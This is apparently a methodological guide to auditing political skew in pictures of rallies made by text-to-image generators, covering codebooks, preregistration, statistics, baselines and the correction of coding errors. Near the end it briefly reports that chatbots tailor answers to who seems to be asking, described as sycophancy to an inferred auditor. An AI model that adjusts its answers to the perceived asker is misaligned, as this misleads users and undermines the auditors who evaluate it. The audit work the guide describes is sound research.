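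Possible generators include OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and the open model FLUX.1-dev, all of which *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* tested in 2026. An auditor can run the open model without prompt rewriting, which helps show whether a skew comes from that step. The auditor should generate each picture in a new conversation, save any rewritten prompts and record refusals.

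### A short codebook

| Group | Variable | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Camera angle | low, eye level, high |
| Composition | Police | absent, present |
| Emotion | Most prominent face | friendly, neutral, angry, afraid, no face visible |
| Crowd size | People visible | under 20, 20 to 100, 101 to 1,000, over 1,000 |
| Crowd size | Ground visible between people in the nearest third | yes, no |
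| Symbols | National flag | absent, in the background, prominent |
| Symbols | Protesters holding weapons | yes, no |
| Errors | Writing on signs | none, correct, contains errors |

The last row comes from Döring and colleagues, whose codebook also covers refusals, visual errors, gender, age, skin tone and body type. They tested it on pictures about menstruation that 15 generators made for an educational brochure. Agreement (Gwet's AC1) was 0.96 for errors in writing but 0.86 for visual errors, probably because a misspelt word is easier to recognise than a slightly wrong hand. They record smiling only for women because they are looking for gender stereotypes, but a political audit should record it for everyone.

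Misspelt signs can make protesters look ignorant, so a generator is skewed if it misspells more signs at one side's rallies than at the other's. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* calls this kind of difference "fidelity bias", meaning that a generator follows equivalent prompts less accurately for one group than for another.

The auditor should choose one main variable before making the pictures, for example whether the most prominent face is angry. If the auditor tests ten statistically independent variables, each at the 5 percent level, there is a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result even if the generators have no skew.

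### Preregistration and a pilot

*Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) is a good model for the practical side of an audit. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis, then made 1,344 portraits with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, half in early March 2025 and half four weeks later. The first author coded the gender of the people shown, and the second independently coded a fifth of the pictures and agreed with the first every time.

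Preregistration makes failed predictions visible. Weinmann and colleagues expected the prompt for a portrait of "a person" to produce mostly men, but 73 percent of the pictures showed women. For "a competent person", the share of women fell to 23 percent, and Stable Diffusion produced 64 men and no women.

One of their planned measures also failed. Coders were going to record whether each person smiled, but everyone smiled in DALL-E's pictures, 97 percent did in Stable Diffusion's, and only two people did in Midjourney's. A yes-or-no variable could show hardly any difference between men and women. The researchers measured the curve of the lips instead and found that women smiled more broadly in the DALL-E and Stable Diffusion pictures. This was a sensible solution, but they chose it after seeing the pictures, and a small pilot would have revealed the problem earlier. National flags could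 cause the same problem in an audit of rallies if a generator adds one to every American crowd, so the codebook above also records how prominent the flag is.

The researchers replaced 59 of Midjourney's pictures of men and women as unusable, nearly a fifth of them, mainly because the face was not fully visible. That is reasonable in a study of smiles and head tilt, but an audit of rallies should not do the same. Masks can make protesters look threatening, so replacing pictures of masked protesters could remove the skew that the audit is meant to detect.

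Weinmann and colleagues used two dates so that their results would not depend on a brief fluctuation. The article combines the dates and doesn't report what changed between them, but the data are public, so other researchers can compare them. With 32 pictures per prompt, platform and date, a comparison for a single prompt on one platform would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the share of women only if the change was about 35 percentage points or larger. The rally audit could make two of its four pictures on the first date and two on the second, then report the dates separately as well as together.

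### One gap for every pair

Each topic gives 12 pictures per side. Suppose police appear in 6 of the 12 gun-control pictures and 3 of the 12 gun-rights pictures. The gap for this topic is 50 − 25 = 25 percentage points. The auditor calculates the same gap for every topic and then analyses the 20 gaps, not the 480 pictures. If the gaps average 18 points with a standard deviation of 35, the result is:

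standard error = 35 / √20 = 7.8

95 percent interval = 18 ± 2.09 × 7.8, or about 2 to 34 points

This would be evidence that the generators show police more often at left-wing rallies, but the size of the skew would be very uncertain.

Analysing the pairs matters because pictures from one prompt can be nearly identical. If all 12 pictures on each side varied independently, and about half of them contained the feature, chance alone would give the gaps a standard deviation of about 20 points. The audit would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average skew of 13 points. If each generator's four pictures were identical, the standard deviation would double, and the skew would have to be about 27 points for the same chance of detection. Real differences between topics increase the skew needed in both cases. Adding topics is therefore usually more useful than adding pictures per prompt.

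The auditor should also report each generator's results separately. If one generator favours the left and another favours the right, their average may show no skew.

### Four baselines

Changing the baseline can change the conclusion even when the pictures stay the same. In this invented example, the feature is the share of men among the people in the foreground.

| Source | Gun rights | Gun control | Difference |
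|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| News photographs | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Image search | 88% | 38% | 50 points |
| Supporters, according to surveys | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The mirrored prompts show that the generator clearly draws the two sides differently. The difference is 10 points larger than in news photographs, the same as in image search results and 30 points larger than among actual supporters. An auditor who reported only one of these comparisons could conclude that the generator is badly skewed or that it is ordinary, depending on which one they chose.

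Each outside baseline has weaknesses. Editors choose dramatic photographs. Image search, which *Hidden Bias in the Machine* used, may now return AI-generated pictures. Surveys describe supporters, who may differ from the people who attend rallies, and they can't show how many faces in a crowd should look angry.

The pictures in the baseline must also match the prompts. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of occupations with its training data. The model seemed to exaggerate gender stereotypes considerably, but the training captions often stated a person's gender and the prompts did not. When the researchers accounted for such differences, the exaggeration became much smaller. News captions create a similar problem because they usually name a town, an organisation or an occasion. The auditor could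 write extra prompts from the captions, so that the generated pictures and the photographs have the same description.

Weinmann and colleagues used an even split between men and women as their baseline. This is close to the real population, so an equal split is also nearly accurate. For rallies, equality and accuracy can conflict. In American states that allow it, some people carry rifles at gun-rights rallies, but hardly anyone does at gun-control rallies. A generator that draws rifles only at gun-rights rallies may be accurate and still have a large skew between the mirrored prompts. Removing the rifles would reduce the skew but make the pictures less accurate.

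An auditor can at least measure accuracy when a picture shows a particular historical event. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) provides a benchmark of 756 groups of participants in real events, with data on their race or gender, to test whether making pictures more diverse makes them less accurate. The prompt "A rally for gun rights" does not refer to a particular event, so there is no record of who attended to check the picture against.

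Auditors can at least make their choice of baseline visible by naming it in the preregistration. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) similarly proposes that users state a target for the people shown, so that others can inspect it and disagree. The mirrored comparison needs no outside data, so it makes sense to report it first. News photographs are probably the best second baseline, because coders can apply the whole codebook to them.

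### Who codes the pictures

Trained coders can record police, flags and camera angle, but whether a crowd looks threatening depends more on the viewer. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for political texts. Researchers comparing news outlets need one definition that all coders apply consistently, while those studying how audiences understand a message need judgements from different kinds of people.

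Hiding the political side from coders (blinding) is easy, but the evidence that it helps is weak. van der Velden and colleagues asked about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States what position a sentence expressed. Some saw the party's name and others saw "X" in its place. Hiding the name did not reduce the effect of people's ideology on their answers, but that effect was close to zero anyway. In an exploratory analysis, hiding the name raised the share of correct answers for vague sentences by about 15 percentage points. For immigration, however, it made people more likely to see a position where the sentence stated none.

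Blinding is also harder with pictures, because the signs usually reveal the cause. Coders could first record faces, police and crowd size with the signs blurred, then code the signs separately. Asking them to guess each rally's side would show whether the blurring worked.

The evidence for politically mixed panels is better. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found that coders' gender and political identity were associated with significantly different labels for American pictures and Dutch texts. An unbalanced panel can create a skew. Suppose Democrats find 30 percent of left-wing rallies and 50 percent of right-wing rallies threatening, and Republicans the reverse. A balanced panel would average 40 percent for both sides, but a panel of eight Democrats and two Republicans would average 34 percent for the left and 46 percent for the right.

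Measuring how differently Democrats and Republicans see a single picture takes many more people. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, used about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political pictures, with roughly 30 Democrats and 30 Republicans per picture. When she split the respondents randomly into two halves, the party differences in one half correlated at 0.74 with those in the other. Collecting 60 ratings for each of the 480 rally pictures would require 28,800 ratings, or 600 people rating 48 pictures each. A smaller panel could still estimate the average party difference across all the pictures.

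### How coding errors change a gap

Two numbers describe a coder's errors on a yes-or-no variable. Sensitivity is the share of pictures with the feature that the coder marks correctly, and specificity is the share of pictures without it that the coder marks correctly. Together they determine the share the auditor observes:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

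| Coder's accuracy | True shares, left and right | Observed shares, left and right |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures 0.8 for both sides | 60% and 40% | 56% and 44% |
| Sensitivity 0.8; specificity 0.9 for left, 0.7 for right | 40% and 40% | 38% and 50% |

Equal error rates shrink a real gap, here from 20 points to 12, but unequal rates can create a gap where none exists. As with face detection, night scenes could make the rates unequal if an AI coder mistakes people in dark jackets for police.

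If the auditor knows the error rates, a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 recovers the true share:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first row, the left's corrected share is (0.56 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for AI models that grade answers, with error rates estimated from human-labelled examples. It requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, and it can give impossible results in small samples. With both measures at 0.8, an observed share of 15 percent becomes −8 percent.

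The more serious danger is using the same error rates for both sides. In the second row, correcting with separate rates gives the correct figure of 40 percent for each side. Using the average specificity of 0.8 for both would give 30 percent for the left and 50 percent for the right, widening the false gap from 12 points to 20.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. An AI judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. The better model was 4.8 points more accurate, but it trailed by 12.7 points in the uncorrected grades and by 33 points after a correction that used the same error rates for both models. Using separate rates for each model gave a gap near zero, with an interval from about −64 to +53 points. Another method, which starts from the human labels and adjusts them using the AI's grades, put the better model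 ahead but overstated its lead.

Estimating separate error rates for each side also requires a lot of hand coding. Suppose an AI coder with both measures at 0.8 codes the rally pictures, and people label 100 pictures per side to estimate its error rates. If the true share is 40 percent, the margin of error for the difference between the sides is about 24 points, even if the pictures are independent. If people coded all 480 pictures accurately, the margin would be about 9 points. AI coders also have particular trouble with symbols. For an audit of this size, it is better to code every picture by hand and use AI coders only as a comparison.

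None of these corrections applies to a question such as whether a crowd looks threatening, because it has no agreed correct answer to measure errors against.

### Adding the text

To compare pictures with text, the auditor can ask each company's chatbot for a paragraph describing the same rallies. Coders then record similar features, such as anger, police and crowd size. They should score the chatbot's opinion on each topic separately, since a chatbot could support gun control and still describe both rallies favorably. The auditor should word the requests alike for text and pictures, because a model's answers can change depending on who seems to be asking.

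Each topic then has a text skew and a picture skew, and the auditor correlates the two across topics for each company. Comparing companies would reveal much less, because there are few of them and their chatbots tend to lean the same way. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, the six models' average scores on the Political Compass Test ranged only from −1.23 to −0.42, on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right).

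With 20 topics, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Even an observed correlation of 0.50 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. Detecting a true correlation of 0.30 with 80 percent probability would take about 85 topics.

Another problem is that each company contributes only four pictures per side for each topic. For a feature that appears in half the pictures, chance alone gives the gap between the sides a standard deviation of 35 points. Suppose the true gaps vary between topics by 25 points, their true correlation with the text is 0.70, and the auditor has measured the text well. Noise in the pictures would reduce the expected correlation to about 0.38, which is not significant. With 20 independent pictures per side, it would be about 0.56, but that requires 800 pictures per company. An audit large enough to find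 an average skew can therefore easily be too small to show whether the pictures follow the text.
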